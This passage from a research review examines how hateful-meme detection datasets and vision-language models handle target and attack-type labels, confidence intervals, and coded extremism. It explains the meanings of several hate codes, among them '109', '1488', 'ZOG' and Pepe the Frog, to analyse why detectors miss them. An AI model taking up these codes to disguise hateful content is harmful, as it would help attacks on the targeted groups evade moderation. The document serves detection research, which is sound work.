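Both detectors have a recall of 75%, but B misses 16 of the 20 attacks on disabled people. Those memes are only 5% of the total, so B makes up for the misses by doing slightly better on religion and race.

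The attack type may help explain the failure. If most of the disability memes are mocking, and B also misses mocking memes about religion, it may have trouble with mocking rather than with disability. To check, researchers would need to compare mocking memes across targets, but a test set with 20 disability memes may have too few of each attack type.

The WOAH labels make it possible to measure a detector's miss rate for each target group but not its false alarm rate, because every harmless meme has the same empty label. Testing whether a detector wrongly flags harmless memes about Muslims more often than those about Christians would require labels for which group each harmless meme is about. *SAFE-MEME* (2024) describes a model that labeled harmless content about Anne Frank as hateful, apparently because she appears so often in the hateful training memes. This single example doesn't show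 how common such errors are.

*From Native Memes to Global Moderation* (2026) reports separate miss and false-alarm rates for seven vision-language models. Some models wrongly flagged many more memes when the prompt was in the meme's own language. The study breaks its results down by language but not by target.

### Scores by label in ExPO-HM

An appendix to the ExPO-HM paper gives scores for each label. Mei and colleagues tested Qwen2.5-VL-7B without training and after four kinds of training, including DPO, which teaches a model to prefer responses with the right answer. These are the F1 scores for attack type, multiplied by 100. The two averages in the last rows treat the labels very differently:

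| Label | Test memes | Untrained | Fine-tuned | DPO | Plain GRPO | ExPO-HM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benign | 341 | 72.3 | 78.7 | 81.2 | 79.6 | 84.6 |
| Dehumanizing | 104 | 36.6 | 43.6 | 44.3 | 36.5 | 62.1 |
| Inferiority | 35 | 14.0 | 5.6 | 22.6 | 12.0 | 46.0 |
| Mocking | 29 | 16.4 | 12.2 | 26.1 | 18.4 | 60.0 |
| Inciting violence | 23 | 19.1 | 18.6 | 20.0 | 23.4 | 59.5 |
| Exclusion | 8 | 37.5 | 22.2 | 19.5 | 21.7 | 61.2 |
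| Contempt | 6 | 5.4 | 9.5 | 6.8 | 5.4 | 53.3 |
| Slurs | 4 | 16.0 | 22.2 | 21.1 | 22.2 | 66.7 |
| Plain average of the seven attack types | – | 20.7 | 19.1 | 22.9 | 19.9 | 58.4 |
| Micro-F1 | – | 44.7 | 58.4 | 63.2 | 61.2 | 75.6 |

Ordinary fine-tuning raised micro-F1 by almost 14 points, but the average for the seven attack types fell slightly. The model became better at recognizing harmless memes and dehumanizing ones, which together make up most of the test set, but no better overall at naming the other attacks.

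Micro-F1 hides this because about 62% of the correct labels are "Benign". A program that answered "Benign" for all 540 memes would get 341 of the 550 correct labels, for a micro-F1 of

$$\frac{2 \times 341}{540 + 550} \approx 0.63$$

This is higher than the scores of three of the five versions, including plain GRPO.

The scores for protected category show the same problem. The untrained model and the plain GRPO model both have a micro-F1 of 64.5, but the average F1 over the five categories is 27.5 for the untrained model and 45.4 for the GRPO model. GRPO raised the F1 for religion from 29.2 to 64.0 and the F1 for sex from 15.4 to 54.9. It also made the model slightly worse on harmless memes, which are so numerous that this small loss offset the gains in micro-F1.

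Macro-F1 has the opposite weakness, because it gives the 4 slur memes as much weight as the 104 dehumanizing ones. A model could get ExPO-HM's F1 of 66.7 for slurs by finding two of the four with no false alarms, or all four with four false alarms. In the first case, finding one more slur would raise the F1 for slurs to 85.7 and the average for the seven attack types by 2.7 points, but micro-F1 by only about 0.2.

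ExPO-HM scores highest of the five versions on every label, so its advantage doesn't depend on a few rare memes. The scores may be a little high because Mei and colleagues tested the finer labels on one of the dataset's two development sets and appear to have chosen model versions and settings using the other, which shares 400 memes with the first.

Like the 2021 competition's scores, these F1 scores don't separate failing to detect hate from naming the wrong attack type. A platform that only wants to know which attacks the model misses would need the share of each type that the model flagged at all, which Mei and colleagues don't report.

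### How many memes a reliable rate needs

A recall based on a few memes could be far from the detector's true recall. The Wilson interval gives a range of plausible values. If a detector finds a share $\hat{p}$ of $n$ memes, the 95% interval is

$$\frac{\hat{p} + \frac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\frac{\hat{p}(1-\hat{p})}{n} + \frac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \frac{z^2}{n}}, \qquad z = 1.96$$

The test set that Mathias and colleagues used for WOAH 2021 has 12 exclusion memes. A detector that finds 6 of them has a recall of 50%, with a confidence interval from 25% to 75%. One that finds 9 has a recall of 75%, with an interval from 47% to 91%. These intervals overlap too much to show which detector is better at finding calls for exclusion.

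These are the intervals for a detector that finds half of the memes with each label:

| Label | Test memes | 95% interval for recall |
|---|---|---|
| Slurs | 10 | 24% to 76% |
| Exclusion | 12 | 25% to 75% |
| Nationality | 42 | 36% to 64% |
| Mocking | 84 | 40% to 60% |
| Religion | 166 | 42% to 58% |

Narrowing the interval to ten points on either side takes 93 exclusion memes. Exclusion applies to 2.5% of the hateful test memes, so researchers would have to collect about 3,700 hateful memes at random to get that many. Searching for exclusion memes or making them would take much less work.

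On the development set, the winning system in the 2021 category task identified 52 of 95 memes attacking religion but only 4 of 26 attacking nationality. Although the samples are small, the 95% confidence intervals (45% to 64% and 6% to 34%) don't overlap, so the system was almost certainly worse at identifying attacks on nationality.

### The same memes for ten groups

Bhaskar, Rizwan and colleagues (2026) made enough memes for *FBHM* to compare groups directly. They created 500 memes, then made a version of each for ten groups: Muslims, Jews, Black people, white people, women, men, transgender people, gay people, immigrants and disabled people. If a detector catches the version about Jews but misses the one about immigrants, the joke's structure can't be the reason, because it is the same in both.

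The test set has 300 hateful and 150 harmless memes for each group, so a recall of 50% for one group has a confidence interval of about 44% to 56%. The harmless memes also name a group, so researchers can measure false alarms by target.

Bhaskar and colleagues tested five vision-language models and U-CoT+, the prompting system that Mei and colleagues also tested. They report accuracy and macro-F1, and these two figures imply the approximate error rates in the last two columns:

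| System, without examples or extra training | Macro-F1, Hateful Memes | Macro-F1, FBHM | Hateful FBHM memes flagged | Harmless FBHM memes flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | 70.0 | 52.4 | 65% | 60% |
| GPT-5-mini | 73.6 | 50.2 | 74% | 73% |
| U-CoT+ | 73.4 | 48.4 | 75% | 77% |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 64.9 | 46.8 | 75% | 80% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 68.3 | 46.0 | 71% | 78% |
| Pixtral-12B | 58.7 | 41.5 | 97% | 98% |

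A coin flip would get a macro-F1 of about 49. Most of the systems find a majority of the hateful memes, but they flag harmless ones about as often. Bhaskar and colleagues found that the systems often flag counterspeech, which uses words similar to those in the hate it criticizes. Harmless captions in unusual fonts or with random capital letters caused the most false alarms.

Some of these false alarms may be open to dispute. One caption labeled harmless mentions 40 years of disliking a group, and the label is hard to understand without the picture. But a researcher who reviewed 200 of the test memes agreed with 188 of the labels, so doubtful labels probably explain only a small part of the result.

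Bhaskar and colleagues report results by target only for Qwen3-VL-8B, in a chart without exact figures, so these results are less informative than the design allows. When the prompt included 32 labeled examples, macro-F1 was roughly 40 to 50 and varied irregularly among the ten groups. They then used 500 FBHM memes to train a small set of numbers that are added to the model's internal activations, and macro-F1 rose to between 70 and 80 for every group.

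The improved model is described as "truly unbiased", but a spread of up to ten points is too wide to support that claim. The model could also make very different errors on two groups with the same macro-F1, missing attacks on one and wrongly flagging harmless memes about the other.

FBHM sorts memes into 25 "functionalities", such as sarcasm that sounds compassionate or hate framed as "opposite day", but does not label attack type. On average, the test set has 18 separate jokes for each functionality, each repeated for ten groups. A model that misunderstands one joke may fail on all ten versions, so the score for a functionality is much less certain than it would be with 180 unrelated memes.

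### Whether explanations make moderators faster

Calabrese, Neves and colleagues (2024), in *Explainability and Hate Speech*, tested explanations on 25 professional moderators at Snapchat. Each moderator judged 2,400 English text posts, 800 in each of three settings:

- **No explanation:** The moderator saw only the post.
- **Generic explanation:** The moderator also saw the policy rule that the post supposedly broke, such as a ban on dehumanizing people because of a protected characteristic.
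- **Structured explanation:** The moderator saw the post with the relevant words marked. In "immigrants are parasites", for example, "immigrants" would be the target and "are parasites" the dehumanizing comparison.

The order of the settings varied, as did the batch of posts in each. In every batch, 80% of the posts were hateful and came with a correct explanation, 10% were hateful but came with a wrong one, and 10% were harmless but came with an explanation for why they supposedly broke the rules. Human annotators wrote the correct explanations, because the best available model had an F1 of only 53% at producing them.

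Structured explanations saved 1.34 seconds a post, or 7.4% of the average 18.14 seconds. The published standard error implies a 95% interval of about 0.7 to 2.0 seconds. At the average saving, a moderator would finish 800 posts about 18 minutes sooner. Generic explanations made no measurable difference (0.02 seconds).

| Effect on individual moderators | Generic | Structured |
|---|---|---|
| Faster | 20% | 36% |
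| No significant change | 52% | 52% |
| Slower | 28% | 12% |

The three moderators who were slower with structured explanations had all started with that setting, so they may still have been getting used to the posts. In a survey afterwards, 84% of the moderators preferred structured explanations. Most (80%) said they looked at generic explanations only when in doubt, and 12% said they ignored them.

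Mei and colleagues cite this experiment as evidence that moderators work more efficiently if they know details such as the type of attack. But a model that outputs only "religion" and "dehumanizing" gives what Calabrese and colleagues call a generic explanation, which had no effect in the experiment. Meme3W's labels are closer to structured explanations because they include the caption words that refer to the target and a box around the target in the picture.

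The experiment used only text, so it is not yet known whether such marks would save time on memes. Moderators can read a short caption quickly, so marking words in it may not help much. An explanation of how the caption changes the picture's meaning might help more, but neither a target label nor a box provides one.

### The duty to give reasons

Article 17 of the European Union's Digital Services Act, a 2022 law, requires a platform that removes or restricts a post to send the user a clear and specific statement of reasons. The platform must give the facts behind its decision, disclose any use of automated tools, and explain which law or clause of its terms the post broke and why. It must also tell the user how to appeal.

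The Act doesn't specifically require target or attack-type labels, but they could help a platform identify the right clause in its terms. If the terms ban calls to exclude people because of their religion, the labels "religion" and "exclusion" match that rule. But the meme about the mosque would get the same two labels as a meme about banning Jews from a school, so the platform would still have to describe what was wrong with the particular meme.

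### When the label is wrong

A wrong label that sounds plausible could mislead a moderator. According to Calabrese and colleagues, a 2023 study by Han Wang and colleagues found that wrong explanations could persuade crowdworkers to change their minds about whether a post was hateful. Well-written explanations can also be wrong. People judged that all of ExPO-HM's explanations supported the model's verdict, but on average rated them only partly helpful. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), which analyzes the justifications that vision-language models write for their verdicts on memes, has a separate category for correct verdicts with flawed reasoning.

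The Snapchat moderators seem to have resisted bad explanations. Their accuracy did not change significantly with either kind of explanation, even on harmless posts that came with a false accusation. They were experienced and could check a marked phrase against a short text.

The experiment could not detect another kind of harm. One hateful post said Muslim countries were full of terrorists, and its deliberately wrong explanation marked the author's "trans boyfriend" as the target. A moderator who believed this explanation would still correctly remove the post, so accuracy would not fall. But if the platform used the explanation in its statement of reasons, its accusation against the user would name the wrong group.

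Wrong labels would probably also be more common in practice than in the study by Calabrese and colleagues, who gave moderators correct explanations for 80% of the posts. ExPO-HM's F1 for naming the protected category ranges from 51.5 for race to 67.1 for religion. Before showing such labels to moderators, a platform should measure how often each one is right on its own memes, and leave out those that are often wrong or too rare to test. It could also ask for the moderator's verdict before revealing the label. The label then couldn't influence the verdict, but it also couldn't help the moderator reach it faster.

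## Coded extremism: what target and attack labels catch and miss

Extremists use codes partly so that moderators will not recognize an attack. An annotator who recognizes one can choose the right target and attack type, but these labels do not distinguish a coded attack from an open one. If no annotator recognizes the attack, the meme is labeled harmless. Many coded memes probably never reach an annotator because of how researchers collect memes. A high score on the datasets described so far is therefore weak evidence that a model can detect coded extremism.

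### How a code works

*From Dogwhistles to Bullhorns* (2023) illustrates coded language with the word "cosmopolitan", which some speakers use to mean "Jewish". Insiders infer from how the word is used what kind of person is speaking, and combine that with its ordinary meaning to work out the coded one. Outsiders hear only the ordinary meaning, and if one of them objects, the speaker can claim to have meant nothing else.

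Like outsiders, software often misses the meaning of coded terms. Perspective API, a commercial system that scores text for toxicity, rates text that uses them as far less toxic than openly hateful text.

Memes suit this kind of communication well because neither the picture nor the caption has to contain anything a moderator would object to. *Deciphering Implicit Hate* (2021) points out that the two can convey ideas that don't fit together, which makes memes easy to take over as dog whistles.

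### One coded meme under each scheme

*Making FETCH! Happen* (2024) lists the number 109 as a dog whistle. It refers to a false claim, popular with white supremacists, that 109 countries have expelled the Jews. A meme could show a packed suitcase by a front door with the caption "109 and counting". Most people would take it for a keen traveler's boast, but someone who knows the code would take it as a call to expel Jews again.

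These are the labels that annotators would probably choose, setting aside the topics each dataset covers:

| Scheme | If the annotators know the code | If they don't |
|---|---|---|
| Hateful Memes | Hateful | Not hateful |
| WOAH 2021 | Religion, exclusion | Empty, empty |
| AHA-Memes | Hateful, exclusion | Not hateful, humor |
| HarMeme | Harmful, community | Harmless |
| Ext-Harm-P (DISARM) | "Jews" as harmed | No harmed entity |
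| Meme3W | Religion and caste, "Jews", no words in the caption, no box in the picture | Harmless, no target |

The labels in the middle column are correct, but the WOAH scheme also assigns "religion" and "exclusion" to the meme about the worshippers outside a mosque, whose caption openly demands that they leave the country. Suppose a test set has 50 open demands like that one and 50 coded ones. A detector that finds all the open demands and none of the coded ones has 50% recall for exclusion, and a researcher could not tell from the labels where it fails.

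Meme3W comes closest to recording that the meme is coded, because its annotators name a target but mark no evidence for it in the caption or picture. But the same fields would be empty for a meme that hints at its target in plain language, so this pattern can at best identify memes that might be coded.

An annotator who understood the suitcase meme could note in a sentence or two that 109 stands for a false claim about expulsions, that white supremacists use it, and that the caption is an attack only for a reader who knows the claim. With such notes, a researcher could count how often a detector misses 109 or the codes of one movement, but none of the schemes in the table has a field for them. The DISARM guidelines mention only the target's ideology. According to Sharma and colleagues, a meme can harm someone by attacking an ideology or belief associated with them, but the labels do not record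 the ideology of whoever made the meme.

### Praise without a victim

Another meme might show a smiling family in a wheat field, with the caption "Find your people" and the number 1488 in a corner. The 14 stands for a fourteen-word white supremacist slogan, and the 88 for the Nazi greeting explained earlier. The meme is an invitation to join a movement and doesn't attack anyone.

The Hateful Memes definition requires an attack on people, so an annotator who followed it strictly would label the meme "not hateful", even after recognizing the number. Another annotator might argue that any Nazi slogan implies that other groups are inferior, and the definition doesn't settle the question. A platform might well remove the meme under a separate rule about extremist organizations, but a detector trained on these labels could learn to treat it like any other family picture.

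The definition also excludes attacks on groups that perpetrate hate, and *AHA-Memes* adopts the same exception. A meme that ridicules neo-Nazis and a meme that recruits for them could therefore both be labeled non-hateful. A model trained on them might learn to associate neo-Nazi symbols with harmless content.

An annotator using HarMeme's labels could even mark ridicule of a neo-Nazi group as harmful to a community, because Pramanick and colleagues count terrorist groups among the communities that a meme can harm. The recruiting meme has no such victim. An annotator might call it harmful to society, a label that covers memes that promote hate crimes or conspiracies, but it doesn't openly promote either.

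A scheme has to record favorable portrayals to describe such a meme. HVVMemes has a "hero" label, but it applies only to named people and groups, so it does not cover 1488. *IRON-Meme* (Bollici, de Giorgis and colleagues, 2026) goes further in labeling 1,110 political memes. For each meme, annotators chose one or more of 38 social and political identities. They then marked whether each belongs to the meme author's own side ("ingroup") or the other side ("outgroup"), and gave it one or more of nine roles: hero, villain, victim, sage, fool, charmer, monster, winner or loser. One example contrasts a climate change denier, labeled as an ingroup sage, with a climate activist, labeled as an outgroup fool.

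In principle, this scheme could record that the wheat field meme presents white people as heroes of the author's side, but it wouldn't record the movement or the meaning of 1488. Annotators also agreed much less on roles than on viewpoint. The average overlap between their answers was 0.53 for roles and 0.79 for viewpoint, where 1 means identical answers.

The wheat field meme would probably not have made it into this dataset anyway, because a photograph of a family with a number in the corner doesn't match a known meme template. Bollici and colleagues kept only memes that do, such as Distracted Boyfriend. This suited their aim of testing whether knowing a template's usual meaning helps a model understand the meme. Knowing it didn't help models identify roles, however.

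### Memes that never reach an annotator

Other datasets lose coded memes in other ways. In Hateful Memes, stock photographs replace the original pictures. The suitcase meme would survive this because its code is in the caption, but a meme about Pepe the Frog, a cartoon character that the alt-right has adopted, probably would not. *They Said Memes Were Harmless — We Found the Ones That Hurt* (Tripathi, Kashyap and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of Pepe with the caption "Welcome to our neighborhood". For readers who know Pepe's history, the greeting is a warning to outsiders. Replacing him with a stock photograph of a real frog would remove that meaning. HarMeme would have excluded the meme altogether, because its researchers left out cartoons.

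AHA-Memes used provisional labels from Gemma-3-12B to choose 5,000 of its 71,000 memes for annotation, so that hateful ones would not be too rare. This is a sensible way to save money, but hateful memes that Gemma misses are more likely to be left out. Suppose, for illustration, that Gemma flagged 3,500 memes, and that half of the 5,000 came from those and half from the other 67,500. A flagged meme would then have a 71% chance of being annotated, and an unflagged one a 3.7% chance. An openly hateful meme that Gemma flagged would be about 19 times as likely to be annotated as a coded one that it missed.

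Keyword searches have a similar effect. Some of MAMI's memes came from hashtag searches, and a misogynist who writes in code has little reason to use a hashtag such as #feminist. Its researchers also read anti-feminist threads, which were a better source of codes because insiders post there for one another and researchers can find their memes without a telling keyword.

### How models trained on rebuilt memes did on the web

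The rebuilt pictures in Hateful Memes could also make models worse at recognizing ordinary memes, coded or not. *Memes in the Wild* tested this in 2021. It collected 2,840 images from Pinterest and ran models trained on Hateful Memes, without further training, on a sample of them.

The table gives F1 scores for finding hateful memes. In the first column the models received the captions that come with the dataset. In the other two they worked from captions that software had read off the image, as a platform would have to do:

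| Model | Hateful Memes, supplied captions | Hateful Memes, extracted captions | Pinterest, extracted captions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late fusion | 0.499 | 0.471 | 0.377 |
| Concat BERT | 0.321 | 0.278 | 0.184 |
| MMBT-Grid | 0.396 | 0.328 | 0.351 |
| Text only (BERT) | 0.408 | 0.320 | 0.327 |
| Image only | 0.226 | 0.226 | 0.351 |
| CLIP features with a trained classifier | 0.556 | 0.556 | 0.569 |

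The late fusion model lost 12 points between the first column and the last, about 3 from errors in reading the captions and 9 from the change to Pinterest memes. MMBT-Grid did slightly better on Pinterest memes than on Hateful Memes with extracted captions, although *Memes in the Wild* concludes that all three models that combine image and text did worse. The classifier that used CLIP's image features transferred best, probably because CLIP had already learned from about 400 million captioned pictures from the internet.

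All of these scores are low. In both samples 37% of the memes were hateful, so a program that flagged every meme would have an F1 of

$$\frac{2 \times 0.37 \times 1}{0.37 + 1} \approx 0.54$$

Only the CLIP classifier beat that, and only slightly, so the experiment is better evidence that the 2020 models were weak than that their performance dropped on the web.

It also couldn't test coded hate. The researchers labeled each Pinterest meme by the search term used to find it, so anything returned for "sexist memes" counted as hateful and anything returned for "wholesome memes" as harmless. They acknowledge that this may miss subtler hate. For example, the suitcase meme would probably appear only in a search for "travel", if it appeared at all.

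Vision-language models have improved a lot since then, so these scores don't indicate how current models would do. Uneven performance across datasets is still a problem, though. The systems tested on FBHM in 2026 all did much worse on it than on Hateful Memes.

### Reading the meme correctly and missing the attack

*AHA-Memes* tested a newer model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, on real memes. Without training on the dataset, the model found only 46% of the hateful test memes. To find out why, *AHA-Memes* had it explain its answers in Arabic and examined the explanations for the memes it had missed.

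The model usually recognized the picture's template and read the dialect in the caption correctly, but it treated implicit attacks on a sect, a religion or women as humor or satire and labeled them "not hateful". It also flagged offensive dialect jokes that the annotators had judged harmless. The researchers conclude that the hardest part is judging whether an implicit attack counts as hate. They give no count of these errors, so it isn't clear what share of the missed memes such errors explain.

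*Beyond Accuracy* lists five kinds of error that vision-language models make, including failure to detect coded or nuanced hate and over-sensitivity to keywords. Relying on hateful words can cause both, because a model that does so will flag a post that quotes those words and miss a hateful meme that avoids them.

A model could fail on the suitcase meme at an earlier step than on the Arabic ones, because it might read "109 and counting" correctly without knowing that the number means anything. So a model can miss an implicit attack because it lacks a fact, or because it has all the facts and misjudges the joke. Target labels might help more with one of these problems than the other.

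### Whether a target label supplies the missing step

A model can label the target of the suitcase meme as "religion" only if it has already learned what 109 refers to, and recognizing that reference is most of what it takes to detect the attack. When a model hasn't learned a code, it lacks the knowledge it needs to produce the target label.

Labels can teach a model what a code means if the code appears in the training data. Fifty memes with 109, all labeled "hateful", would teach a model to associate the number with hate. If they were also labeled "religion" and "exclusion", the model could learn roughly what the number means. This might make it less likely to flag a picture of the number 109 bus, although training on harmless memes with the same number would reduce that error more directly. Neither kind of label would help the model recognize a code that is missing from the training data.

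Training a model to identify whom a meme attacks might help it detect coded memes by making it search harder for a second meaning. A large model's training data probably includes text about 109, but the model may not use that information when asked only "Is this meme hateful?" In the ExPO-HM experiments, the full system recognized "vegetable" as a slur against the person in a wheelchair, while a version with simpler training interpreted it only as a pun. The simpler version had also trained on finer labels, so the labels alone can't explain the difference, but the example shows that a model can have the relevant knowledge and not use it.

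This could also produce more false alarms. A model that always checks for a victim may wrongly identify one in a real traveler's boast about having visited 109 countries.

Target labels seem better suited to Gemini's mistakes with the Arabic jokes, since Gemini apparently had the facts. If it had first written down that a joke belittled a particular sect, it might have been less likely to call the joke harmless. But in most of these datasets, only hateful memes have a target label. A model that learns from them must decide that a meme is hateful before it can name a target, so the label comes after the judgment it is supposed to help with. To avoid this, annotators would have to record whom every meme is about, including the harmless ones. DISARM does something similar by including pairs for people and groups that a meme mentions without harming them.

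### Explicit and implicit hate

*SAFE-MEME* presents two datasets that separate explicit from implicit hate, a distinction the main schemes leave out. Explicit memes contain hateful words or phrases, while the hate in implicit memes becomes clear only through interpretation and background knowledge, as when a caption calls someone "old farm equipment".

The first dataset, MHS, has 3,343 memes, mostly from Google Images. Its training set of 2,233 memes has 795 explicit, 753 implicit and 685 benign ones. Each meme also comes with questions and answers that state the target and explain the context. Some of these record the kind of fact that the other schemes omit, such as the offensive cultural undertones of "old farm equipment".

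The second dataset, MHS-Con, has 1,238 memes: 409 explicit, 420 implicit and 409 benign. Its researchers placed three captions on each picture, one of each kind, so a model can't get the answer from the picture. These are F1 scores on MHS-Con:

| Model | Explicit | Implicit | Benign |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 | 0.730 | 0.441 | 0.804 |
| GPT-4o | 0.694 | 0.401 | 0.861 |
| PromptHate | 0.431 | 0.558 | 0.539 |
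| SAFE-MEME-QA | 0.602 | 0.499 | 0.757 |

Gemini 2.5 and GPT-4o did much worse on implicit hate than on explicit hate, but they seem to have recognized most of the implicit hate as hate of some kind. Gemini was right 94% of the time when it called a meme benign, which would mean it called only about 20 of the 829 hateful memes benign. The same calculation gives about 50 for GPT-4o. Most of their errors were therefore confusing explicit with implicit hate or flagging benign memes as hateful. These estimates are rough because the published scores imply more answers than there are memes in the dataset.

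On MHS, whose memes people had actually posted, only 74% of the memes Gemini called benign were benign, so the model may miss hate more often there.

The researchers built SAFE-MEME-QA to reason in steps. It writes questions about the meme, such as who the target is and whether the hate is explicit, answers them, and bases its verdict on the answers. This is close to the idea that naming the target first helps a model detect a hidden attack. The system worked well on benign memes, but on implicitly hateful ones it scored below PromptHate and at least four other systems that don't use such questions. The systems differ in many other ways, so the comparison doesn't show that the questions lowered its score.

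Implicit hate is also a much broader category than coded hate. Anyone who speaks English can work out why "old farm equipment" is an insult once they see whom it describes, but a reader who doesn't already know the code can't work out what 109 means from a picture of a suitcase. Codes are useful to extremists because they contain neither hateful expressions nor the names of demographic groups, yet 64% of the MHS-Con test memes contain one or the other, compared with 32% in MHS.

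### Kinds of antisemitism

Chandra, Sanchawala and colleagues (2021), in *Subverting the Jewtocracy*, labeled posts by the belief behind the attack. They collected posts with both text and an image from Twitter and from Gab, a site with looser moderation that many people joined after other platforms had banned them. For each antisemitic post, annotators chose one of four kinds of antisemitism:

| Kind | Typical belief | Twitter posts | Gab posts |
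|---|---|---|---|
| Political | Jews control governments or the media | 639 | 736 |
| Economic | Jews are greedy and control finance | 183 | 118 |
| Religious | Jews are enemies of Christ | 124 | 144 |
| Racial | Jews are an inferior race, or the Holocaust did not happen | 482 | 879 |
| Not antisemitic | – | 1,674 | 1,632 |

The WOAH scheme would give all the antisemitic posts roughly the same target, whereas these labels also record the story each post tells about Jews. That story is closer to an ideology than "religion" or "contempt" is, but the labels still don't record which movement tells it or what code it uses.

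The researchers' system, which combined a post's text, its image and any words in the image, correctly classified 91% of Gab posts as antisemitic or not, but only 71% of Twitter posts. On Twitter it missed 22% of the antisemitic posts and wrongly flagged 34% of the others. One possible reason is that Gab users have less need to disguise what they mean.

One of the system's errors was to label a coded joke harmless. The post describes a heartwarming story about Zog, a magical dragon who takes control of the entertainment industry, and includes a picture of a dragon. "Zog" is also an abbreviation for "Zionist occupied government", a conspiracy theory. The word is one of the most frequent in the dataset's political antisemitism class, so the training data almost certainly included the code. The system still missed this new use of it, perhaps because the dragon story looked so innocent.

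The researchers collected only posts that contained at least one word from a list of slurs and general terms such as "Jewish" and "Hebrew", so this post was presumably included because it contained "ZOG" or another listed word. A post with only the suitcase and "109 and counting" would have been left out unless the list also included the number.

Chandra and colleagues also cite a study that tracked how antisemitic memes spread and escalated over time, using about 7 million images and comments from 4chan and Gab. Such studies matter because codes change. A test set collected in one year may contain none of the codes in use a few years later, and a detector that does well on it may have learned only the old ones.

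### Symbols, ideologies and outside knowledge

Extremism researchers have mostly worked with text. *Down the Rabbit Hole* (2023), a review of software for detecting extremism, radicalization and politicized hate speech, found only three studies that used images with text. Those studies relied on Hateful Memes and MultiOFF, a dataset of offensive memes, and neither dataset was collected for its extremist content.

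A few newer resources do label ideologies or symbols. *AHA-Memes* lists one called ArPoMeme, with about 7,300 Arabic political memes labeled for ideology and polarization. *SAFE-MEME* describes OnToxKG, a database that connects toxic symbols with their meanings and with the ideologies that use them. OnToxKG isn't a set of labeled memes, so researchers can't use it to measure how often a detector fails, but they could use it to choose which symbols to test.

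Such a database could also give a detector the facts it lacks. CROSS-ALIGN+, a system by Tripathi and colleagues, identifies the people, objects and symbols in a meme and looks them up in Wikidata, ConceptNet (a database of everyday knowledge) and Hatebase (a database of hateful terms). If it recognizes Pepe, it can retrieve the fact that the alt-right uses him. The model then processes the meme and the fact together.

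On the hateful memes in its test, CROSS-ALIGN+ raised the F1 of Qwen2.5-VL from 61.0 to 74.3, and that of LLaVA-1.6 from 60.5 to 71.4. Outside knowledge alone can't account for these gains, because the system also trained the models, and the versions it was compared with were untrained. The memes came from five familiar benchmarks, including Hateful Memes, MAMI and HarMeme, none of which consists of coded memes. Earlier, *MemeGraphs* (Kougia, Fetzel and colleagues, 2023) also connected memes to a database of background facts. Software linked more people and things to the database than human annotators did, and its graphs were more useful for detecting hate.

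A lookup works only if the system first detects the symbol to look up. Pepe is a distinctive character with his own entry, but a coded number in a caption looks like any other number. If the system looked up every number, it would retrieve hateful meanings for many harmless memes. Someone also has to add each new code to the database, and extremists can change codes faster than volunteers can document them.

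*M-QUEST* (De Giorgis, Chen and Ilievski, 2026) tests background knowledge separately. Its scheme has ten dimensions, including separate ones for the knowledge a reader needs, the community the meme targets, the author's intent and whether the meme is toxic. The benchmark has 609 multiple-choice questions about 307 memes. Questions like these could show whether a model failed on the suitcase meme because it didn't know the code or because it knew the code but misjudged the meme.

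But M-QUEST has the same selection problem as the other datasets. A small model, Qwen3-VL-8B, wrote the questions and proposed answers for 1,000 memes from Hateful Memes. Human reviewers accepted both the toxicity question and its answer for only 307. If the model got a meme wrong, a reviewer would probably reject its question and the meme would be left out, so the remaining memes are ones that a small model could already explain.

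### An experiment on unseen codes

To find out whether finer labels help a model detect coded extremism, researchers could train the same model twice on the same memes. One version would learn only whether each meme is hateful, and the other would also learn the target and attack type. The researchers would then test both versions on memes whose codes don't appear in the training set. If 109 is a test code, they would need to remove every training meme that contains 109 or a variant such as "one hundred and nine".

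Even then, the base model's pretraining data may have included discussion of 109. Some of the test codes should therefore be newer than that data. Comparing results on new and old codes would show whether finer labels only help a model use what it learned in pretraining or also help it interpret unfamiliar codes.

The test also needs harmless memes with the same numbers and characters, such as one about a traveler who has visited 109 countries or one showing a racing car with the number 88. Without them, a model could raise its recall just by flagging more memes. The researchers should compare the two versions at thresholds where both wrongly flag the same share of harmless memes.

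Suppose the version with binary labels finds 50% of the coded memes, and the researchers want an 80% chance of detecting a rise to 60% at the usual 5% significance level. If each version is tested on its own set of memes, each set needs about

$$n = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2 \times (0.5 \times 0.5 + 0.6 \times 0.4)}{(0.6 - 0.5)^2} \approx 385$$

coded memes. Testing both versions on the same memes is more efficient. If only the finer-label version finds 15% of the memes and only the binary version finds another 5%, about 155 memes are enough.

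The formula for 385 assumes that the memes are independent, but ten memes that use the code 109 are not, because a model may detect or miss all ten depending on whether it has learned the code. If the test has ten memes for each code, and results for the same code have a correlation of 0.3, the number needed grows by a factor of 1 + 9 × 0.3 = 3.7, to about 1,400 in each set. A test with many codes and a few memes for each is therefore better. Training is also partly random, so the researchers should train each version several times.

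People who know the codes would have to find the memes and check the labels, which would probably be the most expensive part. *Making FETCH! Happen* has a list of dog whistles they could start from, but the list doesn't include memes that use them.

A third version of the model, trained on short notes instead of target and attack labels, would make the experiment more useful. The notes would explain what each code in the training set means and who uses it. If this version found more of the unseen codes than the version with finer labels did, researchers would have a reason to spend their annotation money on the notes.

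None of the studies described here has run this comparison. MHS-Con has enough implicit memes (420), but few of them are likely to depend on a code, and *SAFE-MEME* does not compare the same model trained with and without the finer labels. The ExPO-HM experiments compared warm-ups on yes-or-no and finer labels, but both versions saw finer labels later in training, and the test memes came from Hateful Memes, which uses stock photographs. Chandra and colleagues had real codes, but their dataset included only posts containing a word they already knew to look for.
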